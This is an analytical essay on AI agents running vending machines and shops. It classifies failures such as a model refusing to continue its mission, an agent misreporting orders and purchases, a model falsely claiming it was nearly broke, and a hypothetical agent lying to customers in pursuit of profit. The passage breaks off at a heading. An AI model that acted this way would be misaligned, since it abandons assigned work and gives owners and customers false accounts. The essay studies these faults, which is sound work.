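# Language-model agents running small businesses: displaced goals or incoherence?

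## Agents that run businesses, and how to tell a displaced goal from incoherence

Since February 2025, researchers have put language models in charge of small businesses and left them running for weeks or months. Some of the businesses were simulated, and the real ones were vending machines in offices, a boutique in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. The model finds suppliers, sets prices, answers customers and, in the more recent experiments, hires staff. Its owners usually assign it one goal, either to make a profit or to finish with as much money in the bank as possible.

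Many of these agents fell short of that goal, often in ways that no human shopkeeper would. They gave stock away, chased customer ratings, started side projects and sometimes stopped trading altogether. One possible reason is that the agent had begun to treat a means to the goal as the goal itself. Happy customers help a shop make money, so an agent sets out to please them and continues even when this is costing the shop money. Another possible reason is that the agent had stopped pursuing any particular goal. Both faults can produce the same financial results, but they need different fixes. An owner can identify and correct for a wrong goal because it leads to errors in the same direction every time, whereas an agent with no stable goal errs differently each time.

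Andon Labs and Anthropic ran many of the experiments. Andon Labs is an AI safety start-up founded in 2023 and based in San Francisco and Stockholm. *Andon Labs*, a profile by its start-up accelerator, Y Combinator, lists a team of eight. According to the company's *Safety Report* (2025), it builds organisations run entirely by AI agents in order to expose safety problems before they cause widespread harm. Its co-founder Lukas Petersson writes in *AI Safety as a YC Startup* that AI progress may by default threaten humanity's existence, and that the company sells mainly to researchers. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, supplied a model and a corner of its office. Its interest was partly economic, because a model is worth more if it can work for days or weeks without help. *Project Vend*, Anthropic's 2025 report on its office shop, presents a small vending business as a good preliminary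 test of that ability. Anthropic was also interested in safety, because an AI able to earn its own money might acquire resources without oversight. Much of the evidence therefore comes from the company that built the agents or the company that built the model, and both chose which episodes to publish.

### How a language model runs a shop

A language model on its own only produces text. To let it act, engineers surround it with ordinary software, called the scaffold, which runs in a loop. The scaffold sends the model its instructions and a record of recent events. The model's reply may contain a request to use a tool, for example to send an email, search the web, change a price or look up the bank balance. The scaffold carries out the request, adds the result to the record and sends everything back to the model.

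*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) built a loop of this kind around a simulated vending machine. Each tool call moved the simulated clock forward by five minutes to five hours, and one tool skipped to the next morning. A run, or one complete pass through the simulation, could last 2,000 messages. Most runs used around 25 million tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write.

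No model can take in 25 million tokens at once. The amount of text it can take in is called its context window, and in this simulation the researchers kept the window small, passing on only the last 30,000 tokens of history. The agent lost anything older unless it had written it down. The researchers therefore gave it a scratchpad for free text, a store of labelled entries (such as a supplier's email address) and a database that finds old passages by similarity of meaning. Anthropic's real shop needed note-taking tools for the same reason. Even after running a shop for a month, an agent works at any given moment only from some instructions, the recent past and whichever notes it has just looked up.

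Notes don't reliably make up for an agent's lack of memory. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) quotes Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs as saying that the agent running the Stockholm café "completely forgets" having placed an order once it drops out of the context window. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna, the agent that manages the San Francisco boutique, forgot a policy it had written. A note can also be false. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes an agent that Andon Labs set to buy supplies for a business conference in June 2026. When dozens of people sent it requests at once, it lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it had never made. It then ordered everything the night before the conference, and the goods arrived barely in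 time.

The agents also cannot do physical work themselves. In the simulation, a second language model stood in for the human worker. It could fill the machine, collect the cash and set prices, but the main agent had to tell it what to do and then ask how it had gone. In Anthropic's office, Andon Labs employees restocked for an hourly fee and also played the wholesaler without telling the agent. The San Francisco shop needed full-time staff because, as Andon Labs explained in the trade outlet Blooloop, general-purpose robots are not quite ready. Andon Labs, rather than the agent, formally employs the staff. In each case the agent relies on reports about its shop that may be late or wrong, and a fair number of its odd decisions result from this.

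### When a means becomes the goal

The idea of a displaced goal comes from the study of bureaucracy. In 1940 the American sociologist Robert Merton published an essay on bureaucrats. Its best-known phrase, which he kept in the later version in *Social Theory and Social Structure* (Merton, 1957), says that goals are displaced when "an instrumental value becomes a terminal value." This means that people come to care about something for itself when they used to care about it for what it brings.

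In Merton's account, an office needs its officials to behave reliably, so it trains them to be strongly attached to the rules. The attachment has to be a little stronger than the work requires, much as an engineer makes the supports of a bridge heavier than the expected load. That extra attachment then shifts from the purposes of the office to the rules themselves. When a case arises that nobody foresaw when writing the rules, the official applies them anyway, and the devotion that usually makes the office efficient makes it useless in that case.

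His example is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew Admiral Byrd over the South Pole. Balchen had applied for American citizenship, which required five years of continuous residence. The expedition took him to Antarctica on a ship under the American flag, to a base in a region that the United States claimed. The naturalization bureau would not treat the base as American soil, so it counted him as having left the country. The residence rule presumably had a purpose, such as making sure that new citizens had ties to the country, but the bureau applied the rule without considering that purpose.

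An AI agent pursues subgoals, such as satisfying customers or settling a refund, as a means to its assigned goal. Subgoal displacement, or subgoal takeover, occurs when the agent keeps pursuing a subgoal, steadily and competently, after that subgoal has stopped serving the assigned goal.

Merton's description of displaced goals fits software better than his explanation of them does. He blamed promotion by seniority, pensions and the solidarity of colleagues who expect to spend their lives together, and a language model has none of these. But a model that keeps notes could displace a goal in another way. Suppose that an agent writes "keep the customer rating above 9" in its scratchpad, along with two paragraphs on why a high rating should raise sales. If it later copies the instruction forward without the paragraphs, it keeps the means but loses the reason for it, and this doesn't require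 the agent to feel anything. Finding out whether this happens in practice requires reading agents' logs.

Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. A car dealer who pays staff by the number of cars they sell can expect more sales, some of them at a loss.

Goodhart's law is easy to confuse with goal displacement. A shop's customer rating is a proxy metric, a number that stands in for the assigned goal. Under Goodhart's law, the rating may stop predicting sales because customers have learned to trade high marks for discounts. This can happen to an agent that still aims only at profit and will drop the rating as soon as it notices the problem. The goal is displaced only if the agent notices and keeps chasing the rating.

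### Five explanations for a failing shop

In describing its persona selection model, Anthropic argues that the AI assistant people talk to is a character, so it makes sense to discuss its goals and beliefs, as readers discuss Hamlet's. A weaker sense of "goal" is enough for judging an agent that runs a shop: the agent has a goal if its behaviour keeps tending towards the same result when circumstances change.

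If **subgoal displacement** is the explanation, the agent will seem to manage the business fairly well, but toward the wrong goal. Customer satisfaction or refund speed, for example, will improve week after week while profit suffers. The logs will include an earlier time when the agent pursued that subgoal for the sake of profit. The agent will keep pursuing it even when it can plainly see that the accounts are bad.

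**Incoherence** means actions that serve no stable goal, contradict each other, or vary widely between identical runs. Researchers have since given it a formal measure. An incoherent agent should reverse decisions without new information, such as cutting a price on Monday and raising it on Tuesday. It will also tend to have both poor financial results and annoyed customers, whereas an agent that pursues popularity instead of profit should at least be popular.

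An agent with a **false belief** keeps its goal but acts on a wrong picture of the world. For example, it may repeatedly tell its worker to shelve a delivery that is still on a lorry. The sign of a false belief is that the agent's behaviour would make sense if the belief were true. If a false belief is the cause, correcting it should fix the behaviour, while reminding the agent to pursue profit should have no effect, because it was already trying to make a profit.

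Another possible explanation is **trained helpfulness**. After a model learns to continue text, its developers train it further, which in Anthropic's account promotes answers in which the assistant is knowledgeable and helpful. The agent would therefore have this tendency before the shop opens, rather than adopting it as a business strategy. In *Project Vend* (2025), its report on the second phase of its office shop, Anthropic suspects that this tendency caused many of the agent's troubles, and compares the agent's decisions with those of "a friend who just wants to be nice." Andon Labs came to a similar view of its own vending agents. If this explanation is right, the agent should be generous in response to requests, starting on the first day, before it has formed any theory about loyal customers, and its generosity should fade when customers stop asking for things.

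Merton called something close to this "trained incapacity," a term he borrowed from the economist Thorstein Veblen for skills that work well in one setting and misfire in another. His example was chickens that learn to come to a bell for food and later come to the same bell when they are going to be slaughtered. A model that has learned to say yes to people is in a comparable position when it has to sell them things.

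**Literal pursuit** differs from the other patterns because it serves the assigned goal. The agent keeps that goal but drops the unstated limits that its owners took for granted, such as honesty. The instructions in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a later simulation, encourage this by telling agents that they will be judged only on their final bank balance. The likely signs are healthy accounts and harm to someone else, such as a customer who never got a refund or a supplier who was lied to. Merton's 1938 essay *Social Structure and Anomie* already treats literal pursuit and displacement as opposite extremes. In some groups, the goal matters so much that people may use "any and all devices" to reach it, while in others, activities that began as means become "ends in themselves."

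### Six tests for an episode

It is not obvious which of these explanations applies in a given case, and agents' own accounts of their conduct are unreliable. An observer with access to the logs can still ask six questions. Does the substitute aim persist? Does the agent pursue it competently? Does the agent sacrifice the assigned goal when it can see that the two conflict? Did the aim start out as a means to the assigned goal? Does the agent return to the assigned goal when reminded of it? Does the same aim appear in repeated runs?

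Persistence is the strongest evidence against incoherence when the agent's circumstances have changed. If an agent is still working on its customer rating three weeks later, with different customers and an entirely new history in its context window, it is hard to call the agent simply incoherent. But trained helpfulness also persists, because training affects every reply. So does a line in a notes file that the agent copies forward out of habit and never acts on.

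Language models can write fluent emails for almost any project, including pointless ones, so the quality of a single message is weak evidence that an agent has a goal. A series of steps that build on each other is better evidence. For example, an agent might survey customers, find that they dislike waiting, and change supplier, after which its rating rises. That sequence is difficult to produce without an aim. Failing to produce one is less conclusive evidence that the agent has no aim, because a weak model might have a displaced goal and pursue it badly.

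A central part of the definition is that the conflict must be visible to the agent. Selling below cost is not evidence of a changed goal if the agent did not know the cost, and a figure that an investigator finds in the logs may have left the agent's context window days before the decision. In the second phase of its shop, Anthropic changed the inventory system so that the agent could always see what it had paid for an item. A loss-making sale after that change is therefore stronger evidence of a changed goal than one before it. But even a loss that the agent knowingly accepted is weak evidence by itself, because many sensible businesses lose money on purpose for a while.

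In principle, an investigator can tell displacement from trained helpfulness by checking how the aim began. If the agent gave a reason when the aim first appeared, such as "regular customers will spend more," the aim came in as a means to another goal. If the agent was giving discounts before it had written anything about loyalty, the aim probably did not start that way. But models are good at supplying reasons. An agent may give a discount because someone asked nicely and add a business reason in the same message, which would make the written record misleading. An aim can also come from outside, as when a customer proposes a score or a manager sets a sales target.

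Reminding the agent of its assigned goal and watching what it does is the only one of the six that involves intervening, so it ought to be the most informative. Andon Labs found that reminding its agents of profit, and asking them to consider whether their plans were feasible, was an effective counterweight to customers' demands. Anthropic's first shopkeeper announced the end of discount codes after a similar talk, but was offering them again within days. The agent's first reply is almost no evidence, because a model with a habit of agreeing with people will agree with the person giving the reminder, so an observer has to look at what it does over the following week.

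Even a relapse can have several explanations. The agent may have returned to its old aim, new customers may have asked for new favours, or the reminder may have dropped out of the context window. Putting the reminder in the permanent instructions rules out the last explanation. The reminder's content also matters. In the first vending simulation, the software told stalled agents to continue their mission, and several stayed stuck. That is unsurprising if they were mistaken about a delivery, because the message contained no facts about deliveries.

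Repeated runs are the best check on incoherence. If five copies of an agent start from the same position and all end up trying to please customers at the expense of profit, chance is an unlikely explanation. The agreement could still come from shared training, or from a confusing email that misled every copy in the same way. Different results don't establish incoherence either. If one copy finds a cheap supplier in the first week and another doesn't, two agents with the same goal can have very different bank balances by midsummer. It is therefore better to compare what the agents were trying to do than how much they earned.

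Backlund and Petersson also ran each model only five times. If a behaviour occurs in one run out of five on average, five runs will miss it completely about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). A real shop provides even less evidence, because it has a single history that can't be rerun.

The explanations can also combine, and in a long episode they probably will. Trained helpfulness leads an agent to grant a discount when a customer asks. The agent then writes a note saying that discounts build loyalty, and because of the note it keeps giving them whether or not anyone asks. Displacement is by then a fair description, though it would have been wrong in the first week. In another case, a false belief about a missing delivery leads to a week of frantic, contradictory emails. The incoherence is real, but it began with an ordinary mistake. It therefore makes sense for a diagnosis to state which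 part of the episode it covers and which fault came first.

### A shop with a discount

An invented example shows how the tests work. A shop sells 100 items a week at $2.00 each. It pays $1.50 for each item, so it makes 50 cents an item and $50 a week. Customers rate the shop 7 out of 10. The agent running it introduces a 20% discount, which cuts the price to $1.60 and the margin to 10 cents. Weekly sales rise to 110 items, the rating rises to 9, and weekly profit falls to $11.

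The discount was a terrible way to make money that week. The agent gave up 40 cents on each of the 100 items it would have sold anyway, or $40, and gained 10 cents on each of ten extra sales, or $1. It would have had to sell 500 items at the new margin to make $50 again.

But the week is very weak evidence about the agent's goal, because several explanations fit the same $11 profit. Perhaps the discount was an investment. If the ten extra sales continue after the price goes back to $2.00, the shop will make $55 a week, and the extra $5 will repay the lost $39 in the eighth week. Perhaps the agent wrongly forecast 600 sales, which would have made $60. It may have given the discount because a customer asked for one, or on a whim. Even literal pursuit fits, if the agent is trying to drive the machine next door out of business and plans to raise prices afterwards.

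The agent's response to that figure is the informative part. If it restores the old price and notes that ten extra sales cannot make up for a discount on the other hundred, then profit was its goal throughout and its forecast was wrong. If it keeps the discount for two more weeks and records in advance the sales it will need afterwards to justify doing so, it is making an investment, possibly a bad one, but still for profit.

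Now suppose that the agent reports the rating of 9 as a triumph and raises the discount to 30%. The price falls to $1.40, and the shop loses 10 cents on every item it sells. The case for displacement is strong if the agent keeps this up for a month while it can see the losses, takes sensible steps to push the rating higher, and has an early note in its files about satisfied customers coming back to spend more. The case would be stronger still if four other copies did the same and if adding a reminder about profit to the permanent instructions changed nothing.

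Other behavior would suggest other explanations. An agent that cancels the discount at once and then grants it again to the first person who asks looks like it is showing trained helpfulness, and a week without requests would help confirm this. If the agent has copied the $11 into its notes as $110, correcting the figure should end the discount without any discussion of priorities. An agent that charges $1.60 on Monday and $3.00 on Tuesday, then spends Wednesday asking about the lease on a van, is probably incoherent, particularly if a second copy starting from the same Monday does something unrelated. Putting up a sign that offers 20% off a list price of $2.50 would be literal pursuit, because the agent is selling at $2.00 again and profit may well recover, but it has lied to customers.

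The hardest case to classify is an agent that keeps the 20% discount for another month and explains that loyalty takes time. The agent may have a displaced goal and a plausible excuse, or it may sincerely overestimate how loyal customers will become. Showing it whether the customers who came for the discount ever buy anything at full price can help distinguish the two. If they don't and the agent still keeps the discount, overestimating their loyalty no longer explains its decision.

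## February 2025: breakdowns in simulated vending machines

In the first of these experiments, the vending machine, its stock and its money existed only in software, so Backlund and Petersson could start the same business many times and compare the results. They wanted to know whether an agent could keep doing an easy job for a long time. In *Autonomous Organizations*, an interview with the two founders on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Backlund says that any adult could run such a machine and that a simple algorithm could do it passably.

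### How the simulation worked

The agent started with $500 and paid a daily fee of $2 for the machine's location. The machine had twelve slots, six for small items and six for large ones. If the agent failed to pay the fee for ten days in a row, it went bankrupt and the run ended early. Otherwise the run continued to the 2,000-message limit, which the founders did not reveal to the agent.

To get stock, the agent searched the web for popular products and nearby wholesalers, then emailed the wholesalers. If a wholesaler was real, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote a reply in its name overnight, using information about what the company actually sold. An order had to state the products and quantities, a delivery address and an account number to charge. The goods took a few days to reach storage, and the agent received an email when they arrived. It then had to tell its simulated worker to move them into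 the machine.

GPT-4o also set each product's normal price, its usual daily sales at that price, and its price elasticity, which is how sharply sales fall as the price rises. With an elasticity of 2, charging 10% above the normal price would cut sales by about 20%. The simulation then adjusted sales for the weekday, the month and the weather, penalised a machine with too many different products, and added random noise. The final score was the agent's net worth, meaning its cash, the coins still in the machine and its unsold stock at wholesale prices.

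The simulated customers bought things but never spoke. Nobody asked the agent for a discount or a favour, and the founders had not instructed the suppliers to be difficult. Trained helpfulness, which complicated the later experiments in real shops, therefore had very little opportunity to affect the agent's behaviour here.

### High averages and terrible runs

Backlund and Petersson tested nine models, with five runs planned for each. They also had one person do the job for five hours through a chat window, with the same tools and no prior knowledge of the task. These are the results for the human and for the models whose breakdowns appear below:

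| Agent | Mean net worth | Lowest net worth | Mean units sold | Lowest units sold | Average day sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,217.93 | $476.00 | 1,560 | 0 | 102 |
| o3-mini | $906.86 | $369.05 | 831 | 0 | 86 |
| Human (one run) | $844.05 | $844.05 | 344 | 344 | 67 (end of run) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594.02 | $439.20 | 375 | 0 | 35 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373.36 | $264.00 | 23 | 0 | 8 |
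| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $338.08 | $157.25 | 104 | 0 | 50 |

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, since replaced by newer models, finished on average with more than two and a half times as much as the human. In its best run, it tracked how many units of each product remained and how fast they sold. It also noticed that weekends were busier, which the human did not. Even in that run, when the machine ran low, the agent ordered new goods instead of using those in storage, so it ended up with a large pile of stock.

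Only three of the five Sonnet runs made money, however, and at least one sold nothing. OpenAI's o3-mini made money in four of five. An owner who puts an agent in charge of a shop gets one run, so a good average doesn't help much if one run in five is a disaster. The founders later came to the same view and now rank models by their worst run, as they explain in The Cognitive Revolution.

All five Sonnet agents started with the same training, instructions and $500, yet some ran a decent business and others collapsed within weeks. If training had given the model a fixed preference for something other than profit, all five should have drifted toward it. The variation fits incoherence, but it also fits a simple mistake that some agents made and others happened to avoid.

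Net worth is a poor guide to how badly an agent broke down. In the most famous failure, Sonnet reported its daily fee to the FBI. By its own count it had lost $24 and still had $476, which equals its lowest final score and is higher than the average for either Claude 3.5 Haiku or Gemini 2.0 Flash. An agent that stops doing anything loses very little money. A later model, Claude Sonnet 4, had a lower worst score of $444, but Petersson recalls no comparable breakdown in its runs.

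### A delivery that had not arrived

Most of the breakdowns began when an agent assumed that its order had arrived because the expected delivery date in the confirmation had come. But the simulated day began in the morning, and the delivery could come later. The agent told its worker to fill the machine, the worker found nothing in storage, and the attempt failed with an error. Waiting for the arrival email would have solved the problem. Instead, the agents treated the error as a crisis and stopped running the business so they could deal with it.

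*KiranaBench* (Churiwal, Arora and colleagues, 2026), a simulation of an Indian neighbourhood shop, describes the original failures as forgotten orders and misread delivery schedules, not bad arithmetic. Such mistakes are almost bound to happen in a long run. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) starts from the simple case of a model that gets each step right with probability *p*, so its chance of completing *t* steps without an error is *p*ᵗ. At 99.9% accuracy per step, the model would have only about a 14% chance of completing 2,000 steps without an error (0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.135).

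This calculation counts every error as fatal, but an agent can recover from misreading a delivery date. The goods were still coming, and the agent could have put them in the machine that afternoon. The false belief explains why an agent sent its worker to an empty storeroom, but not why some agents were still in trouble hundreds of messages later.

### Sonnet closes the business

The shortest Sonnet run lasted about 18 simulated days. The agent wrongly believed that its order had arrived, and it could not get the goods into the machine. It also thought that it would fail after ten days without a sale, when the actual condition was ten days of unpaid fees. It had hundreds of dollars in the bank, so it was in no danger of failing.

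By message 190 the agent was searching the web for ways to contact a chief executive about a "vending machine system failure." It emailed an executive team that did not exist. At message 245 it gave formal notice that the business was about to close.

The simulation had no procedure for closing a business, so the $2 fee continued, and the agent concluded that someone was stealing from it. At message 311 it complained to "All Departments" about unauthorized charges. At message 359 it reported an ongoing cybercrime to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which the founders had not programmed to reply.

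Whenever an agent answered without using a tool, the scaffold sent it a standard reminder to continue its mission. Sonnet refused, saying that the business was dead and was now a matter for law enforcement. After further reminders, it wrote an imitation entry in a federal crime database, then a notice attributed to the laws of physics that declared the business "metaphysically impossible." At message 471, it announced in brackets that it was completely silent. The run continued for another 600 messages, and the last reply was blank.

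A chain of false beliefs explains the emails up to and including the one to the FBI better than a displaced goal does. According to Petersson, the agent gave up to save the money it had left. That is a reasonable decision for an agent that is supposed to make a profit and believes that it can't. If the business really had closed, somebody would have been taking $2 a day from its account without permission. Each step follows from the last, and the agent never knowingly gave up profit for something else.

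By the later messages, the agent had become incoherent. It spoke for the laws of physics, and no belief about a vending machine would make that useful. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) calls this kind of change a meltdown and describes it as a move from coherent but incorrect behaviour to looping, self-contradiction and invented tool results. It proposes detecting meltdowns automatically by calculating the entropy, or unpredictability, of an agent's recent tool calls.

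Sonnet's refusal is weak evidence of a changed goal, because the reminder could not correct Sonnet's beliefs. Petersson suggests in The Cognitive Revolution that repeating the same reminder might even have contributed to the failures. The log offers some support for this, because the agent quoted the reminder's wording in its refusal and promised to give the same answer to any further message.

The second-shortest Sonnet run went wrong more quietly. The agent had not understood how to stock the machine, but it blamed its poor sales on the location. It looked into permits for a new site, tried to get an employer identification number (a tax number for American businesses) and set up meetings with vendors about other locations. Finding a better site could have been a good subgoal if the old one had been the problem. But the move never served profit, so it can't have stopped serving it, and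 there is no sign that the agent saw any conflict between the two. The agent seems to have acted on another false belief, with some competence. Explaining to it how to stock the machine would have tested this interpretation.

### Haiku demands $30,926.50

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller Anthropic model, had a breakdown that is harder to classify. In one run it paid a supplier, Adrian Everett, $272.50 for an order. It checked its inventory once, before the goods arrived, and wrongly concluded that Everett had taken the money and sent nothing.

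The agent then emailed Everett every day. At first it gave him 30 days' notice of legal action, and over time it cut the notice to one second. In one email, it demanded a full refund, $154 for the location fees it had paid in the meantime, and at least $30,500 for the destruction of its business, for a total of $30,926.50.

The sum is correct. The agent claimed 77 days of fees at $2 a day, which is $154, and $272.50 + $154 + $30,500 = $30,926.50. Much later in the run, it put the damages at $54,520.50 over 124 days. If it calculated that figure the same way, the refund and 124 days of fees account for $520.50, leaving $54,000 for the destroyed business. So it seems to have updated the fees correctly but increased the rest of the claim by $23,500 for no visible reason.

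The agent's language also became extreme. It told its worker to prepare a "total nuclear legal intervention," with a small claims court filing, a press release and a social media campaign. The worker had no way to help with a lawsuit, though it could have put Everett's goods on sale.

This episode is the experiment's best candidate for subgoal displacement. Getting the money back began as a means to the assigned goal, because a refund would have restored over half of the agent's starting capital. The false belief explains the first complaint but not months of them. Even if Everett had kept the money, an agent that bought nothing else would still have had $227.50, enough to order from another supplier. A shopkeeper interested in profit would have done so while continuing the dispute. By day 77 the fees would have reduced the balance to $73.50. The agent knew about these losses, because it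 listed them in its demand.

The agent also seems to have kept its aim after losing the evidence for it. Haiku's context window filled up after 32 days on average, so by day 77 the original order and the failed inventory check had probably dropped out. A record of the dispute remained, perhaps in the agent's notes or just in its daily emails, each of which gave it a reason to write the next one. This resembles the process suggested earlier, in which an agent copies an instruction forward and loses the reason for it.

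There are two objections to calling this displacement. One is that the agent wasn't competent. Its daily emails and correct sums show some skill, but it demanded $30,926.50 within one second, and an impossible demand is a bad way to get a refund. The other is that the agent may not have seen a conflict between the refund and profit. It blamed Everett for its losses, so it may have thought winning the dispute was the only way to save the business.

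Telling the agent that the goods were in storage could have helped to settle the second point, but nobody tried this. If it had then stocked the machine and apologised to Everett, that would have suggested that the false belief was the main cause of its behaviour, whereas further demands for compensation would have suggested that the dispute had become a goal in its own right. The automatic reminder was of little use here, because the scaffold sent it only to agents that answered without using a tool, and sending an email counts as using one.

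The most plausible reading is that Haiku held a false belief, a subgoal then took over, and Haiku pursued it less and less coherently. Backlund and Petersson published this as a single example, so it isn't evidence that Haiku would usually behave this way. Haiku's other runs also went badly, with sales stopping on day 8 on average, but that doesn't show that it tried to sue anyone in those runs.

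### o3-mini types out its commands

o3-mini's worst run started with the same mistake about a delivery, followed by a search for somebody who could fix it. Then the agent stopped calling its tools properly. Instead of writing its requests in the fixed format that the scaffold recognised, it described them in ordinary English. At message 758 it wrote that it would now advance the simulation to the next day. Nothing happened, because the scaffold saw only text. The scaffold sent its reminder, and the agent wrote almost the same sentence again. This continued for about 1,300 messages, until the run ended.

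o3-mini's run is the plainest case of incoherence in the experiment. Haiku pursued a goal for months, even if it was the wrong one, whereas o3-mini pursued none. It wrote about waiting for the next day, which was exactly what its original problem required, but it never noticed that the day was not changing. It agreed with every reminder to use its tools and then didn't use them. No other aim had replaced profit, and no belief about deliveries could explain the behaviour.

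The failure was also rather mundane, and it was partly due to the software around the model. A scaffold that replied "you described a tool call but did not make one" might have ended the loop at once. The loop would also have reinforced itself, because by the end nearly all of the model's context was a record of its own repeated mistake. If each message was 15 to 20 tokens long, 1,300 of them would have taken up roughly 20,000 to 26,000 tokens of the 30,000-token context window.

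### Two Geminis despair and one recovers

Google's Gemini models tended to give up. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro failed to understand that its orders had not arrived, and it wrote that it was down to its last few dollars and "hoping for a miracle." This was false. It still had about half of its starting money and could have checked its balance with one tool call.

Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote at message 245 that its business had failed and it could not continue. More than 700 messages later, it begged for something to do and offered to look for cat videos or write a screenplay about a sentient vending machine. It wrote about whether it was just a collection of algorithms, then began to describe itself in the third person, as a character in a story who listlessly checked its inbox. At message 1,081 it noticed the date on an old email, which showed that the goods had arrived after it tried to stock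 the machine. The agent asked its worker to try again, and it made some sales.

This recovery comes closest in the experiment to properly testing the false-belief explanation. If the scaffold sent a reminder with every second message, the agent received about 360 of them between its surrender and its pleas for work. They did not get the business going again, but one fact about a delivery did. If the agent's goal had changed, learning the date of an email would probably not have sent it back to selling snacks. But for hundreds of messages in between, the agent produced text that served no purpose, so the false belief had led to incoherence as it did with Sonnet, though here the incoherence was reversible.

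### Was memory the problem?

An agent might fail because a small context window makes it forget things, or because a window full of text confuses it. To examine these possibilities, Backlund and Petersson compared the average day each model's window filled with the average day its sales stopped. The correlation was only 0.167, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect positive one. Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its window filled, while Haiku stopped selling 24 days before its window filled.

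The correlation is weak evidence. It rests on nine points, and one of them, Gemini 2.0 Pro, is far from the others, with sales stopping on day 25 and the window filling on day 111. That model's average and lowest scores are identical, which suggests that they come from a single run. Without that model, the correlation rises to about 0.81. Even the higher figure wouldn't show that full windows cause breakdowns. An agent that sends fewer messages a day takes more days to fill its window and more days to reach any given point in its run, including the point where it fails. The gaps for individual models are more informative. If Haiku's window didn't fill until day 32, a full window can't have ended its sales on day 8.

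A second test gave GPT-4o mini 10,000, 30,000 or 60,000 tokens of history, and the model did worse with more. This counts against forgetting as the main cause, since an agent that fails because it has lost old information should do better when it keeps more of it. The result fits better with the idea that long inputs are confusing. Backlund leaned towards that idea in a June 2026 interview with Latent Space, recalling that "very filled up context windows" had crashed the models. But performance also declined in the runs with only 10,000 tokens, far below the 100,000 or more that every model tested could accept.

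Both tests measured the amount of text in the window but not its content. Sinha and colleagues later separated the effects of the two in a much simpler task. They gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, and asked them to keep a running total as the words came up. They then rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong. Even with a perfect history, the models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, which is an effect of length. Accuracy fell further as the researchers inserted more errors, even in larger models.

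This would help to explain why a small mistake about a delivery grew into a disaster. After a few days, Haiku's context window contained a series of furious emails to Everett, and the most likely next email was another furious one. The explanation has limits, because Sinha and colleagues studied wrong sums rather than false accusations. They also found that "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, were largely unaffected by their earlier errors, yet o3-mini, a model of that type, repeated one mistake for 1,300 messages.

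Backlund and Petersson also tested whether financial pressure caused the breakdowns, again with GPT-4o mini. Raising the daily fee to $5 ended every run within 100 days. Removing the fee did not increase sales, because the agent tended to get stuck waiting for the next day. So the daily fee can't be the only reason agents stopped trading, and it may even have kept this one working. If the agent's goal had shifted subtly to mainly avoiding losses, it would have no reason to act when waiting was free, but a model that had drifted into a habit of waiting would look the same. The result is also weak evidence about Sonnet, whose complaint to the FBI was about the fee.

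All of these comparisons involve very few runs. In the standard set-up, two of GPT-4o mini's five runs made money and the other three failed early, so one more good run would have changed its average considerably. The human comparison is weaker still because it has only one participant. They thought they were very unlikely ever to go bankrupt, however often they played, but they stopped after 67 simulated days, when Sonnet was on average still selling.

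### The same mistake in 2026

Later models mostly don't break down in this way. In the Latent Space interview, Backlund says that they now always survive the full simulated year of Vending-Bench 2, the successor to this simulation. A run in *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a simulation in which an agent manages 20 vending machines for 180 days, shows the change clearly. On day 170, an agent using the model Kimi K3 tried to restock seven sites with goods that were not in the warehouse, while an order was still on its way. The system rejected all 49 of its instructions, and the agent ended the day and waited for the delivery.

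Kimi K3 could manage a business badly without any sign of a crisis. It had the lowest average score of the five models that Shi and colleagues tested. In another run, it ordered 80 more units of a product that it had not sold for weeks, with 2,158 already in the warehouse.

Small models can still stop running their shops entirely. In *KiranaBench*, which appeared in the same month, Churiwal and colleagues found that LFM2.5-8B-A1B, a small open-weight model, abandoned its shop and lost slightly more than a shop with no manager. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b traded throughout but lost considerably more, because it kept buying goods it could not sell.

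## Spring 2025: Claude runs an office shop at a loss

After the simulation, Andon Labs wanted to try the same job with real customers. Petersson says in Latent Space's *Reality* that people would probably have vandalised a machine in a public place, so the founders pitched the idea to Anthropic, already a client. Anthropic gave them space in its San Francisco office. The founders built the first version in about three days by reusing nearly all the code from Vending-Bench and replacing the simulated parts, such as the sales. The journalist Sherry writes in *An AI Ran a Vending Machine for a Month* that the run lasted from 13 March to 17 April 2025. Anthropic calls it phase one of Project Vend.

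### A fridge, some baskets and an iPad

The shop was a small refrigerator with baskets stacked on top and an iPad for self-checkout. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran it under the nickname Claudius. (Petersson remembers the model as Sonnet 3.5, but Anthropic named it as 3.7 that June, when events were fresher.)

According to its instructions, Claudius owned the machine and had a one-line goal: "Your task is to generate profits from it by stocking it with popular products." It would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The instructions also described it as a digital agent that could hire Andon Labs for physical work. Anthropic also told Claudius that it could sell unusual items as well as snacks and drinks.

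The line about profit includes a means to that goal, which is popular products. An agent that came to care too much about popularity could have taken the idea from its original instructions.

Claudius could search the web, keep notes, change prices at the checkout and send emails. Andon Labs answered the emails it sent to wholesalers, but Claudius was not told this. Its customers were Anthropic employees, who messaged it on Slack.

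The founders had expected Claudius to study its sales figures, restock whatever sold well and try out new snacks. They had not designed the shop to take orders, but customers placed them. Petersson wanted Claudius to treat a request like a vote, and perhaps to stock an item once five other people had asked for it, but he says it usually just did what people asked. Customers in the office were also good at haggling with Claudius, whereas in the simulation, Backlund and Petersson reported, the one human player had haggled with suppliers.

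Customers were also trying to make Claudius misbehave. Lewis-Kraus's *What Is Claude?* reports requests for meth, broadswords and flails. Claudius turned down the swords because "Medieval weapons aren't suitable for a vending machine!" Anthropic confirms that Claudius refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances. So it could refuse a customer, but its developers had trained it to do this for dangerous requests and not for bad prices.

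### Where the money went

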